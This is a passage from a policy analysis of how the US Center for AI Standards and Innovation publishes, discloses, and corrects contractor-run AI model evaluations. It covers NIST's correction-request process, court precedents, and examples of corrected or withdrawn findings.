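The regulation fits AI testing surprisingly well, although it was written with thermometers and weights in mind. A developer that gets a good result for one version of its model will want to use that result to sell the next version. But the regulation binds "the NIST customer," and it is unclear whether a developer that volunteers a model for testing is one. The Center should put the same terms into its testing agreements rather than depend on the regulation.

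Scale AI's early publicity shows how easily a partnership with the government can sound like government approval. In February 2025, Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles* advertised "AISI-approved AI model evaluations." FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, which drew on a company release, reported that the institute had chosen Scale as the first outside evaluator "authorized to assess AI models on its behalf." A developer reading this might reasonably think that passing Scale's test meant passing the government's.

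The institute had presumably approved of the methods in some sense, since it was going to develop them jointly with Scale, but that is different from approving every evaluation that uses them, let alone the models that do well. "On its behalf" also conflicts with the template, under which neither side is the other's agent. "Using methods developed with the AI Safety Institute" would have been more accurate. The 2026 announcement is worded more carefully and calls DualChem the first benchmark to result from the agreement. It still appears on a company page that ends by inviting readers to "talk to our experts" about their data needs, which makes the research announcement hard to separate from advertising.

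If a partner makes an exaggerated claim, the Center's remedies are mostly contractual. Under the template, it could raise the dispute with the officials who signed the agreement or end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The quality rules would not help a competitor who objected, because the claim would be the company's and NIST would not have disseminated it. A public statement from the Center that it has not approved the product would probably do more good than ending the research.

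#### When developers cite government tests

Developers have a similar incentive when they describe government testing of their own models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with the Center and UK AISI that include joint work to test Microsoft's frontier models and assess their safeguards. It called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems." That is true of testing in general, but a customer should not trust a model more just because its developer has agreed to let the government examine it, since signing an agreement produces no test results.

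The problem is worse in system cards, which can mention a real result that the public can't see in full. A sentence such as "the Center and UK AISI tested this model before release" is accurate even if the testers found serious faults. To be useful, the card would have to state which version they tested, how much time and access they had, whether the safeguards were on, and what they found. It should also state whether the institute wrote the passage or the developer summarized the institute's findings. Since the developer controls the card, the Center's best protection is a term in the testing agreement that lets it correct factual errors about its own work. A right to approve the whole passage would give the Center more control, but would also mean that it endorsed the passage.

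### When the contractor is invisible

Hidden authorship is the opposite error, and outsiders find it harder to notice. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the Center at least credits the university researchers who developed some of the benchmarks, so a reader can look up how those benchmarks work. NIST's announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation credited the Center's partners on the private benchmarks only in general terms, so a reader could not tell from it whether any of them also worked for a company in the comparison.

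The most worrying case would be a contractor with a conflict of interest. If the Center published the Claude trial from the earlier example under its own name alone, nobody outside would know that Deloitte had graded the plans, or that Deloitte does a lot of business with Anthropic. Even if the grading were fair, readers would be unable to allow for the risk of bias, and a critic who later discovered the connection would have good reason to ask what else the Center had left out.

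The Center may have reasons to keep a contractor anonymous. A small firm that holds questions about pathogens may not want to attract thieves, and a developer that knew who was writing the next test might try to hire the writers or learn the questions. The contract may also promise confidentiality. None of these reasons requires the Center to hide that an outsider did the work. It could write that "a contractor with current business ties to one of the developers graded the answers, and NIST staff regraded a fifth of them," which would tell readers most of what they need.

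NIST's guidelines already call for it to identify the sources of general information, such as brochures and directories, "to the extent possible," subject to confidentiality and security. A test score that could lose a company customers is much more important and deserves at least the same disclosure of sources.

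## Requesting a correction and what follows a refusal

A developer that thinks the Center published the wrong score can ask NIST to correct it, whether Center staff or a contractor made the mistake. Filing is free and does not require a lawyer. But the part of NIST that published the score decides the request, a senior NIST official decides any appeal, and the courts have given very little help to people who lose at both stages.

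### Who can file, and what to include

NIST accepts correction requests from any "affected person," defined as anyone who "uses, benefits from, or is harmed by" the information. The definition covers individuals, companies, associations and state governments, and it does not exclude foreign companies. The developer of a low-scoring model would qualify, as would a hospital that chose a model because of the report or a contractor whose work the Center misdescribed.

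The request must be in writing and goes to the director of NIST's Management and Organization Office, by mail or email. It has to include five things:

1. The requester's name, address, and telephone number or email address.
2. A statement that the request is made under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554.
3. A precise description of the information, including where and when the requester found it.
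4. An explanation of how the requester is affected.
5. The quality standard that the information fails to meet, and why the requester believes it is wrong.

NIST takes no action on a request that omits any of these. It tells the requester what is missing, usually within 60 days, and the requester can then fix and resubmit the request.

NIST also rejects requests if the correction "would serve no useful purpose." This exclusion is meant for information that expires after "a stated short period of time," such as atomic time, which is out of date almost immediately. Correcting the Center's score for a model that has since been replaced is still useful if the report gives no expiry date and companies still run the model. Even for short-lived information, a requester can challenge an error that NIST keeps repeating.

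If an agency has used the score in a proposed rule that is open for public comment, NIST treats the correction request as a comment on the rule and answers it when the rule is final.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

The Management and Organization Office forwards a complete request to the chief of the NIST division that published the information. The chief first assumes that everything in the request is true and considers whether it would breach the quality standards. A developer that has not seen the contractor's records can therefore get past this stage with a specific and plausible allegation. The chief then investigates and decides, without a hearing, whether to make a correction.

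This gives the first decision to the people with the best access to the evidence and the most reason to defend the result. It is also a little unclear who would make that decision at the Center, since NIST's procedure is written for a division with a chief. The Center's director would be the natural choice, but in November the Center had no permanent leader.

NIST aims to send a decision, or an estimated date for one, within 60 days. It may not take more than 120 days unless the requester agrees. NIST adopted the 120-day limit, along with several other rules for replies, from OMB's 2019 memorandum. NIST must answer the requester's data quality arguments point by point, keep its views on policy out of the answer, and show a draft to OMB, a White House office, before sending it.

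If NIST refuses, the requester has 30 days from the date of the decision to appeal to the Associate Director for Laboratory Programs. The appeal must include the original request, any correspondence about the refusal, and the requester's reasons for thinking the refusal was wrong. Nobody who worked on the first decision may work on the appeal. The associate director's answer is the Commerce Department's final decision. It usually comes within 60 days, though the 120-day limit does not expressly apply to appeals.

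A successful request may not lead to a new report. NIST can correct or withdraw the information, post a notice online, issue a press release, or write to the people concerned. It chooses based on the size of the error and how much it affects the use of the information. The procedure does not provide for compensation.

### The burden of proof and the peer review presumption

The requester has to prove both that a correction is necessary and what kind it should be. Peer review can make this harder, but NIST's guidelines are inconsistent about when it does.

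OMB would let NIST presume that its own papers in outside journals are objective because the journals had them reviewed. In its passage on reviewing scientific work before publication, NIST declines to do so and treats journal review as just one more check. In its passage on corrections, however, NIST presumes that information is objective if it has been through "formal, independent, external peer review," and review by a good journal normally meets that description.

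A requester challenging a journal article should cite the first passage, which is more specific and explicitly gives up the presumption. NIST could answer that the second passage is the one written for correction requests. The two passages would be consistent if the presumption applied only to reviews that NIST commissions. That rule would be sensible, because NIST can see what those reviewers were asked and what they said, but NIST has not adopted it in writing.

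For influential information, the presumption applies only if the review met the requirements of the Peer Review Bulletin. A developer might therefore want to argue that a report was influential, because NIST would then lose the presumption if the review did not meet those requirements.

None of this matters much for the Center's current website reports, because NIST has not identified any outside peer review of them. If the Center starts using outside reviewers, a developer who requests a correction will have to explain what the reviewers missed. That should be easy if the problem was in test logs the reviewers never saw, but it will be much harder if they considered the same objection and rejected it.

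### NIST's 2025 encryption case

NIST's public list of correction requests includes one case from 2025. The case was about encryption, but it concerned a performance figure that NIST had taken from an outside testing project, which makes it the closest precedent for a dispute over a contractor's score.

Daniel J. Bernstein, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, belongs to the team behind Classic McEliece, an encryption system designed to resist quantum computers. In March 2025 NIST published a report, NIST IR 8545, explaining why it had chosen a different system to standardize. A table of computing times in the report gave 114.189 million processor cycles for generating a key with one version of Classic McEliece. The team's own documentation gave a median of about 35.977 million, less than a third as much.

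Bernstein first asked for errata informally, in a thread on NIST's public mailing list, *Classic McEliece* (Bernstein, 2025). A NIST scientist replied that the figures were only meant to be representative. Six days later Bernstein filed a formal request, *Section 515 of Public Law 106-554* (Bernstein, 2025), in which he argued that NIST had presented measurements of old software as measurements of the current version. He pointed out that the outside project's website had carried a warning since at least April 2024 that its numbers were out of date. He cited NIST's rules that third-party information must be "of known quality" and that measurements need a statement of uncertainty, and he asked for a corrected table and an apology.

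NIST (2025) refused on August 4, after 89 days. It said that reports in the NIST IR series are "fundamental research communication" and so fall outside the guidelines. It also argued that the request would fail even if the guidelines applied, because NIST had copied the number accurately, the warning had appeared only after it collected the data, and it was free to prefer one set of benchmarks to another. It added that a better figure for key generation would not have changed its conclusions.

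Bernstein appealed five days later with better evidence. His *Appeal under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554* (2025) traced the number to liboqs, a software library containing a modified copy of his team's code with a slower sorting routine. On his own computer, generating a key with the library took about 126 million cycles, which fell to about 40 million when he restored the original sorting routine. He published the commands so that others could repeat the test. His complaint about the number was correct, but the new evidence showed that his first explanation, that NIST had used an old version of the submission, was wrong.

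NIST rejected the appeal on January 22, 2026, after 166 days. It blamed a 43-day government shutdown for the delay, but even without the shutdown the appeal would have taken about twice the usual 60 days. The associate director stood by the data and considered it inappropriate to replace one of 48 figures with a figure from another source. The decision does not discuss Bernstein's experiment.

Bernstein had an interest in the outcome, since he helped develop the system and helps run a competing benchmark project. NIST may also be right that the figure made no difference to its choice. But Bernstein had the better argument about the figure itself. He complained that it was for different software than the label said, and NIST mostly defended the accuracy of its copying, which doesn't show that the label was right. NIST said it was "confident" in the label but offered no measurement to support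 this.

According to Bernstein's appeal, NIST also made a copying error in a neighboring table, where it listed a figure for operations per second as thousands of cycles. NIST's first reply did not address his point about missing uncertainty, despite the rule that it must answer point by point.

#### The research exemption

NIST's first reason for refusing matters more for AI evaluations than the dispute over cycles, because it could remove a whole series of reports from the correction process.

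NIST's guidelines give it some support, since they exclude "fundamental research communications" from the scientific information they cover. But its letter goes further than another passage in the guidelines, which places these communications outside OMB's guidelines. The letter changed this to "the OMB and NIST Guidelines."

Bernstein's main counterargument is that OMB exempts only research that scientists publish as their own, whereas NIST IR 8545 announced an official decision under NIST's name and logo. The report seems unlikely to count as its writers' personal research.

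For now, NIST applies its own reading, so anyone planning to challenge an AI evaluation has reason to check how the Center published it. A report posted on the Center's web page is still a good candidate for a correction request. If the same report had a number in NIST's technical series, NIST would probably give the same answer as in Bernstein's case.

### A sample request against a contractor's score

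In the earlier example, a model completed 124 of 200 tasks, or 62%, in a contractor's test, and the developer blamed 15 of the failures on a crashed tool. Suppose the Center has published that score in a report on its web page. The contractor accessed the model through the developer's online service, so the developer has its own logs of the 15 attempts.

The developer's request could follow this outline:

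1. *Requester.* The company's name and address, and the email address of someone who can answer technical questions.
2. *Legal basis.* "We submit this request under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554."
3. *Information.* The report's title, date and web address, the row of the table with the 62% score, and the date the company downloaded it. The company should also save a copy, in case the page changes.
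4. *Effect.* "Two customers cited this score when they ended talks with us," with letters or emails attached if the customers agree.
5. *Breach and reasons.* The score is not accurate, and NIST did not know the quality of the contractor's data. The company attaches its logs for the 15 attempts and asks the Center to compare them with the contractor's.

The developer should then ask for a rerun of the 15 attempts with the same version of the model. If that version is no longer available, the developer could ask the Center to publish the score without those attempts, 124 out of 185 (67%), and explain the change. It cannot simply demand 67% at the outset, because nobody knows how the model would have done on those tasks. If the contractor reran them, the score could be anywhere from 62% to 69.5%.

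Other complaints about the same report would have very different prospects.

| Claim | Likely result at NIST |
|---|---|
| A crashed tool caused 15 of the failures | Should succeed if the contractor's logs agree |
| The contractor tested an older version than the report names | Should succeed, since the score has the wrong label |
| The score has no margin of error | Should succeed, but the remedy is only to add one |
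| The contractor also works for a rival, and the report does not disclose this | May lead to a disclosure; does not show that the score is wrong |
| Another benchmark would have been fairer | Will probably fail; NIST treated this as its own choice in 2025 |
| The report was influential and needed peer review | Will probably fail, because NIST says it publishes nothing influential |
| The contractor exaggerated the result on its own website | Will fail unless the Center directed or could approve the post |
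| Agencies should not stop buying the model | Will fail, because this is a policy argument |

The developer should lead with the crashed tool and leave out the weakest claims. If a request makes eight complaints, NIST can easily answer the seven weaker ones. The request also shouldn't depend on a theory about how the error happened. Bernstein's first theory was wrong, and NIST spent part of its reply rejecting it.

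NIST's 2025 defenses would be less convincing here. It could not easily say it had only quoted an outside source, because it ordered and paid for the test. It also could not say the source was beyond its control if the contract gave it the logs.

The Center might argue instead that the error was too small to matter, but that wouldn't justify leaving a fault it knows about and can fix. The margin of error on 124 out of 200 is about 7 points either way, so a corrected score of 67% would be inside the original range, but that margin covers only chance variation between tasks.

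The developer may wait a long time even if it wins. If NIST uses its full 120 days, the developer takes 30 days to appeal, and the appeal takes 60 days, the process lasts 210 days. Bernstein's process took 260 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four weeks after the Center's report on GLM-5.2, so several newer models could come out before a correction.

### How often people use the process

NIST's list of correction requests, last updated in July 2026, includes no challenge to an AI evaluation. That is good evidence that nobody had filed one, but not proof, because the list omits at least one earlier request. In that request, made in 2020, a group asked NIST to correct its report on the collapse of 7 World Trade Center, a building near the Twin Towers. The group later sued over NIST's refusal.

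Correction requests are rare across the government. *Information Quality Act* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, covered 30 agencies in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Sixteen had posted a total of 87 requests, and the other 14 had posted none. The Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Interior Department accounted for 61 of the requests. The remaining 13 agencies with requests averaged two each over the five years.

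One reason may be that the process was hard to find. In 2006, GAO found that only 4 of the 19 agencies with guidelines had an "information quality" link on their home pages. People who did file often appealed, and GAO's *Information Quality Act* tracked 39 appeals from requests made in 2003 and 2004.

OIRA, the office within OMB that oversees the rules, has since published two decades of figures on correction requests. *Information Quality Act of 2000* (2025) shows that the big regulatory agencies received a large share of the requests, as one would expect if companies mostly use the process to fight regulations. It lists each outcome after any appeal and puts requests that agencies sent to another process in a separate category. OIRA warns against reading trends into the figures, because agencies kept their records differently and the collection method changed in 2019.

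Success rates for correction requests would be a poor guide to an AI case because they count a request to fix a typo the same as a request to withdraw a risk assessment. They also don't separate refusals where the agency was right from those where it was stubborn.

E&E News' *Biden EPA official challenges legality of DOE climate report* describes a recent correction request from Chris Frey, a former head of research at EPA, challenging an Energy Department climate report. Frey objected to how the department chose the report's authors and how they compiled it. A developer could similarly object to how the Center chose a contractor, but it would still have to connect that objection to a fault in the published information.

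The campaign group White Coat Waste filed the other request on January 29, 2026, about remarks on dog and cat research that an official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made on an agency podcast. At the end of May, when the 120 days were up, NIH (2026) wrote that it expected to answer by July 28, which was day 180. It did not ask in the letter whether the group agreed to the delay. The 120-day limit evidently depends on the agency's willingness to observe it.

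### Why courts have refused to help

A requester who loses the appeal has no further recourse within NIST but may consider suing, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. The main obstacle is that judges have not found a right to correct information in the Information Quality Act.

The leading case is *Salt Institute v. Leavitt*, a 2006 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. A salt industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce objected to government statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and they wanted the data from the government-funded trial on which the statements relied. The court held that the groups had no standing to sue because they had not lost anything that the law protected. The Act orders OMB to write guidelines but, in the court's view, does not give anybody outside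 the government a legal right to information or to its correctness.

Congress told OMB that its guidelines must require agencies to let affected people "seek and obtain" correction. Judges have given more weight to the fact that this is an instruction to OMB than to the word "obtain", though one could reasonably argue that "obtain" suggests more than a right to ask. Kelly (2021), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs' Opposition*, supported plaintiffs in Massachusetts who wanted a court to hear such a case against the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

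NIST has already won a lawsuit over a refused correction request, *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2023). The group behind the 2020 request believes explosives brought down 7 World Trade Center, while NIST had concluded that fire did. The court held that the group had no standing, because the Act requires no disclosure and the guidelines only set internal standards for agencies. The group had also spent several hundred thousand dollars on a study to rebut NIST, but the court ruled that paying for its own research did not create an injury. The court added that a judge can only order an agency to do what the law requires, and NIST had already published the report the law required.

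A developer could point to lost sales, a more ordinary injury than that group's, which might satisfy the first part of the standing test. It would still have to show that a court could order a correction, and the *Salt Institute* reasoning is just as damaging on that point.

Two other appeals courts rejected claims on narrower grounds. In *Prime Time International v. Vilsack* (2010), a cigar company challenged the charges it had to pay toward a federal program for tobacco growers and wanted the Agriculture Department to correct the information behind them. The D.C. Circuit rejected the correction claim without relying on the absence of a right. Under OMB's guidelines, material from adjudications, in which an agency decides a particular party's case, does not count as disseminated. The court accepted this as a reasonable reading of the Act because Congress had told OMB to write the guidelines.

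The Ninth Circuit handled *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015) similarly. W. Scott Harkonen, a drug company executive convicted of fraud over a press release about a clinical trial, objected to how the Justice Department described his conduct in its own press releases. The department refused to change them because its guidelines, like OMB's, exclude press releases. The court deferred to that exclusion and ruled against him, without having to decide whether the Act gives anyone a right to sue.

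The difference between these cases could affect where a developer sues. NIST's headquarters are in Maryland, which is in the Fourth Circuit, and the Commerce Department is in Washington, D.C. Federal courts covering each place have found that the Act creates no rights for outsiders. But a plaintiff can generally sue a federal agency where the plaintiff lives, and many American AI companies are in California, in the Ninth Circuit, where the question is slightly more open. A Chinese developer with no American home would probably have to sue in Maryland or Washington.

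### What *Loper Bright* changes

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and must decide for themselves what it means. The ruling probably helps requesters very little, though it may seem to call the cases above into question.

The judges in *Salt Institute* read the Act themselves, as *Loper Bright* now requires, and found no right in it, so the decision did not depend on deference.

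*Prime Time* and *Harkonen* did depend on deference, so they are more open to challenge. A court that has not ruled on the point could now ask whether Congress meant "disseminated" to exclude press releases. But the Supreme Court said that its decision did not overturn earlier rulings that had relied on deference. And where Congress has authorized an agency to fill in the details, judges must respect that choice as long as the agency stays within its limits. The Act expressly requires OMB to write the guidelines, so OMB has a strong claim to such authority.

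The developer would do better to challenge NIST's research exemption. Congress assigned OMB to write government-wide guidelines, and NIST's own guidelines must conform to them. If OMB excludes only research that scientists publish as their own, a judge might well conclude that NIST cannot exclude an official report by giving it a series number. NIST could ask for deference to its reading of its own guidelines, but the Supreme Court limited that kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). These arguments would matter only if the developer could first get a judge to hear the case.

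### Suing over the report itself

Instead of relying on the Information Quality Act, a developer could ask a court to set aside the test report as arbitrary. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows this only for a "final agency action." The action must complete the agency's decision-making and either determine someone's rights or duties or have other legal consequences.

It is hard to show that the Center's reports meet the second requirement. A low score can drive customers away from a developer, but it does not prohibit anyone from selling or buying the model. The Center also often calls its findings preliminary, so the government can argue that the reports fail the first requirement too.

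*Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA* (1988) is an older case with very similar facts. Two agencies had published a guide to respirators for workers who remove asbestos. The guide recommended the most protective kinds over others that the government had also certified. Manufacturers complained that the guide was ruining the market for their products. The D.C. Circuit held that they could not challenge it because it gave advice and did not change what anyone was legally allowed to make or use.

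The Fourth Circuit took the same approach in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), which concerned an EPA report that classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer. Cities and businesses restricted smoking after the report came out, but they made those decisions themselves, so the court did not treat the restrictions as legal consequences of the report.

A court therefore probably cannot review an ordinary AI test report, even if the report is wrong and does serious commercial harm. One can reasonably argue that this is unfair, since a warning from a government laboratory can do as much damage as a minor regulation. The counterargument is that agencies would publish far fewer warnings if every company they criticized could take them to court. Companies cannot sue the government for defamation either, because Congress has kept its immunity from libel and slander claims.

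The answer would change if a law or rule attached consequences to the score, because a developer with a weak case against the report may have a much better one against an agency that acts on it. Suppose the General Services Administration barred agencies from buying any model that scored below 70% on the Center's security tests. A developer whose model scored 62% could challenge the ban. The contractor's crashed tool would then matter a great deal, because the court would consider whether the agency had good evidence for the ban.

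The developer should treat the correction request as preparation for a lawsuit, even if it never sues. The request gives the government the developer's evidence early, and an agency that later relies on the score will find it harder to claim that nobody warned it.

### The House bill

The Information Quality Assurance Act, H.R. 6329, would strengthen the correction process for some information, but it would not let requesters sue. Representative Lisa McClain of Michigan introduced the bill on December 1, 2025, and a House committee approved it 43 to 0 the next day. The House passed it in February 2026, and it reached the Senate on February 25, the last step listed on congress.wiki. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

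The bill before Congress would require agencies to make their correction procedures available for the influential information behind their rules and guidance, so it would have little effect on a free-standing Center report. The bill's definition of influential includes a clear and substantial impact on "important private sector decisions," which is closer to OMB's broad test than to the narrow one NIST gives its managers.

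The more useful part for contracted work would require an agency to put the "critical factual material" behind a rule in the public record, normally before or when it issues the rule. If the agency proposed the rule for public comment, people could comment on that material too. In the purchasing ban example, the material could include the contractor's test results.

The bill would still protect confidential material. An agency that withheld some of it would have to explain why and describe any steps it was taking to increase access. If someone else's rights prevented publication, the agency could also name the rights holder and explain how to request a full copy, but it would not have to. A developer therefore could not count on learning which contractor held the records.

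The bill also provides no new money, so agencies would have to prepare these records with their existing staff. A requester whose appeal failed would be in much the same position as Bernstein, since the bill has no provision on court review.

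## Correcting or withdrawing a published finding

NIST can correct a report without receiving a correction request, for example if its own staff discover a mistake or a contractor admits to one. The Commerce Department's 2026 integrity order requires NIST to correct honest errors and tell the people likely to have used the information. But NIST's detailed instructions for changing a publication cover only its numbered technical reports.

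### Four ways to change a technical report

NIST (2020) gives the instructions in a procedure for its technical series. Each report in the series has a digital object identifier (DOI), a link that keeps working if the file moves.

| Change | What it may alter | What the reader sees | Example in an AI report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet replacement, in the first 10 days only | Spelling, grammar and formatting | Nothing; the new file has the same DOI | A misspelled word |
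| Errata update | Ambiguous wording, but no substantive technical information | A new copy with "update" in its DOI | Explaining that a ± figure is one standard error |
| New revision | Data, results or guidance | A numbered version with its own DOI | Changing a score from 62% to 67% after a rerun |
| Withdrawal | The status of the whole report | A cover page with the reason and any replacement | Retracting a test in which the contractor invented answers |

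NIST cannot use an errata update to replace a wrong score. When Bernstein disputed a computing time in NIST's encryption report, he first asked for errata, but NIST would probably have needed a full revision to change the figure. This rule may make authors more reluctant to fix a number, since a revision is more work and looks like a bigger admission of error. It also prevents them from changing a result and calling it a clarification.

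A silent edit, which replaces a published report without notice, is harmless as long as staff use it only to change presentation. If they used one to change a score, a buyer who had quoted 62% and a critic who later found 67% at the same link would each think the other had misread the report.

A withdrawn report normally stays online behind its cover page, but NIST decides case by case whether to remove a report from distribution. Removal would make sense for an AI report that accidentally included instructions for an attack. A report with a wrong score should stay available, because people who relied on it may need to work out how the error affected them.

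People who saved a report before it was corrected may not know about the correction. According to NIST, since August 2022 the PDF of a technical report may include a button that links to the current status of that version. Readers with an old copy that has the button can use it to find out about a revision even if they missed the announcement.

### Reports on web pages

The procedure does not apply to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is an ordinary web page with no series number. CAISI marked the page "Released May 1, 2026, Updated May 2, 2026" without explaining what had changed, so readers cannot tell from the page whether the update corrected a comma or a score. In the technical series, NIST could have corrected a comma without notice the day after release, but it would have needed a new revision to change a score.

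The change was probably small. NIST puts similar date lines on other web pages, including its page about the technical series, so the line may be routine. But a reader who did not save the first version can't confirm from the page that the change was small.

Epoch AI has a better practice for its own web reports. Its page on the software test SWE-bench Verified includes a dated log of changes with version numbers. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its agent software and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It changed the version number to 2.0.0, retested key models and left the older results off its default chart. When it made a smaller change in March, it noted that it did not expect the change to affect existing scores. The Center could have done the same for V4 in one line, such as "May 2: corrected a chart label; no scores changed."

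### Faults in the test setup

If a test setup was faulty, the Center should rerun the affected tasks and publish a revision. If it can't rerun them, it should estimate how much the fault could have changed the score. It should withdraw the score if the possible change is large or can't be estimated.

Education officials had to make this decision about the 2006 Program for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares students across countries. The US government had hired the research company RTI International to run the American part. Cavanagh (2007), in *Printing Errors Invalidate U.S. Reading Scores on PISA*, reported that a printing error had shifted the pages of the test booklets. Questions referred students to a passage on the "opposite page," but the passage was on the previous page.

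Officials at the OECD, which oversees PISA, estimated that the fault could have changed reading scores by up to 6 points, more than they considered acceptable. They discarded the American reading scores but kept the mathematics and science scores, where the effect was only about 1 point. Nobody could repeat the test under the same conditions a year later, so the United States lost its comparison with the reading results of 2000 and 2003. RTI agreed to return $500,000 of its $4 million contract.

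The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the agency in charge, had approved an error-free electronic version of the test. The agency received a printed booklet while testing was under way, but nobody noticed the problem. When RTI raised doubts in July 2007, an NCES official needed "about 10 seconds" to see that the reading test was ruined. The equivalent check in an AI evaluation is to read some transcripts of what the model received, because the software may deliver the contractor's written instructions incorrectly even when the instructions themselves are fine.

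The UK AI Security Institute disclosed its own setup error along with the test result. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

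If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the comparison between the models is still fair. But the head start makes the result weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into such a network from an ordinary attacker's starting position. The institute could settle this by fixing the error and running the test again. The computing would be cheap, since GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost an estimated $50.

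The institute disclosed the error at the start, so Thesis9 could mention it in the opening paragraph of its story three days later. A correction in January would probably have reached far fewer of the people who had read that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts.

### Broken or leaked test questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a problem in real software. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and had software engineers check the tasks. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

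OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tasks were broken. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

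That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. GPT-5.5 scored 81% in the Center's V4 evaluation, which left little room to show that another model was better. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 tasks, which o3 could mostly solve.

The second reason is contamination, meaning that models had been trained on test material. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. In one case, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from only a short piece of the task description.

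OpenAI had an interest in how its models compared with others, but it was criticizing a benchmark it had helped build, and it published examples from its own model. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5-10% of the tasks were faulty. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still reports scores on it.

Broken tasks and contamination need different remedies. If the Center knows which tasks are broken, it can remove them, recalculate the score from the stored answers and publish a revision. It cannot subtract the effect of contamination, because nobody knows how many tasks a model would have solved without having seen them. A dated note is the better remedy there, unless the contaminated test was the main evidence for a conclusion, in which case the Center should withdraw the conclusion.

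The Center published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, before OpenAI published its audit. The Center could not have reported the audit then, so a dated note would be enough.

The V4 evaluation is different because CAISI published it more than two months after the announcement. A footnote on the page explains why CAISI's scores on the benchmark tend to be low, but the page does not mention OpenAI's findings. It describes two other benchmarks as "held-out and uncontaminated," so a careful reader might guess that CAISI was less sure of the rest. NIST's rule on third-party information requires disclosure of limitations, so CAISI should have disclosed this one at the start and should now correct the text.

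The Center does not need to withdraw the report. SWE-bench Verified had at most a tenth of the weight in the overall score, and removing it would probably put V4 somewhat further behind the leading American models. The four models scored within 8 points of each other on that benchmark, compared with 37 points on the Center's private software test.

### Contractor misconduct

The Gold Standard Science order defines scientific misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, but not honest error. Fabrication and falsification usually call for withdrawing the finding. Plagiarism does not necessarily make a score wrong, so the Center could sometimes correct the credits instead.

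Suppose a contractor invented the answers to 10 of 200 tasks. The Center could remove those 10 and recalculate, but it would have little reason to trust the other 190. The contractor could have invented its logs too, so the Center would need evidence from someone else, such as the developer's record of requests to its model or a cloud company's bill. If that evidence confirmed the rest of the runs, the Center could publish a new version. It should also check earlier reports that used the contractor's work.

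The order prohibits employees from knowingly relying on information that results from misconduct, so the Center could not keep citing the score once it knew the score resulted from misconduct. The period before then is harder, because the contractor's investigation of itself may take months and NIST's procedure for technical reports has no formal warning for a result under investigation. The Center could still add a dated note that it is checking the contractor's data. It should do so as soon as it has a credible allegation, without accusing the contractor of misconduct.

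### Models that change after the test

A finding can be correct when the Center publishes it but mislead people later if the developer changes the model. In UK AISI's first test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

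The first result was still accurate for the version tested, so it needed only a dated note linking to the newer result, not a correction. With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. However, the newer version also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

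NIST authors can review an old technical report and have the library add a note that it "is current as of" a certain date. For an AI evaluation, a note of when the developer replaced the tested version would be more useful.

### A withdrawn federal report

In November 2013 the US Department of Education published an analysis of School Improvement Grants, a program for turning around the country's worst schools. According to the analysis, about two-thirds of the schools had improved. The department withdrew the analysis a few weeks later. Klein (2013) reported in *U.S. Department of Education to Redo SIG Analysis Due to Contractor Error* that the contractor, the American Institutes for Research (AIR), had left out too many schools.

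Some exclusions were reasonable. For example, when a state changed its high school exam, nobody could compare high school scores from before and after. But AIR had dropped all the grant schools in such states, including elementary schools whose exam had not changed. The analysis covered only about half the schools that had joined in the program's first year. This looks like an honest error rather than falsification, since the department had openly listed reasons for excluding schools.

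AIR did the analysis again. The corrected report included 100 more schools in mathematics and 131 more in reading, according to HuffPost, though it still left out 40% of grant schools. Education Week's *New SIG Analysis Yields Same Old Conclusion* (2014) compared the two versions:

| Average gain in share of proficient students | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, schools that joined first | 8 points | 7 points |
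| Mathematics, schools that joined a year later | 2 points | 1 point |
| Reading, schools that joined first | 5 points | 3 points |
| Reading, schools that joined a year later | 1 point | 2 points |

The main conclusion held up, but the reading gain for the first group shrank by two-fifths. The department could not have known this in December, so it was right to take the analysis down while AIR redid it.

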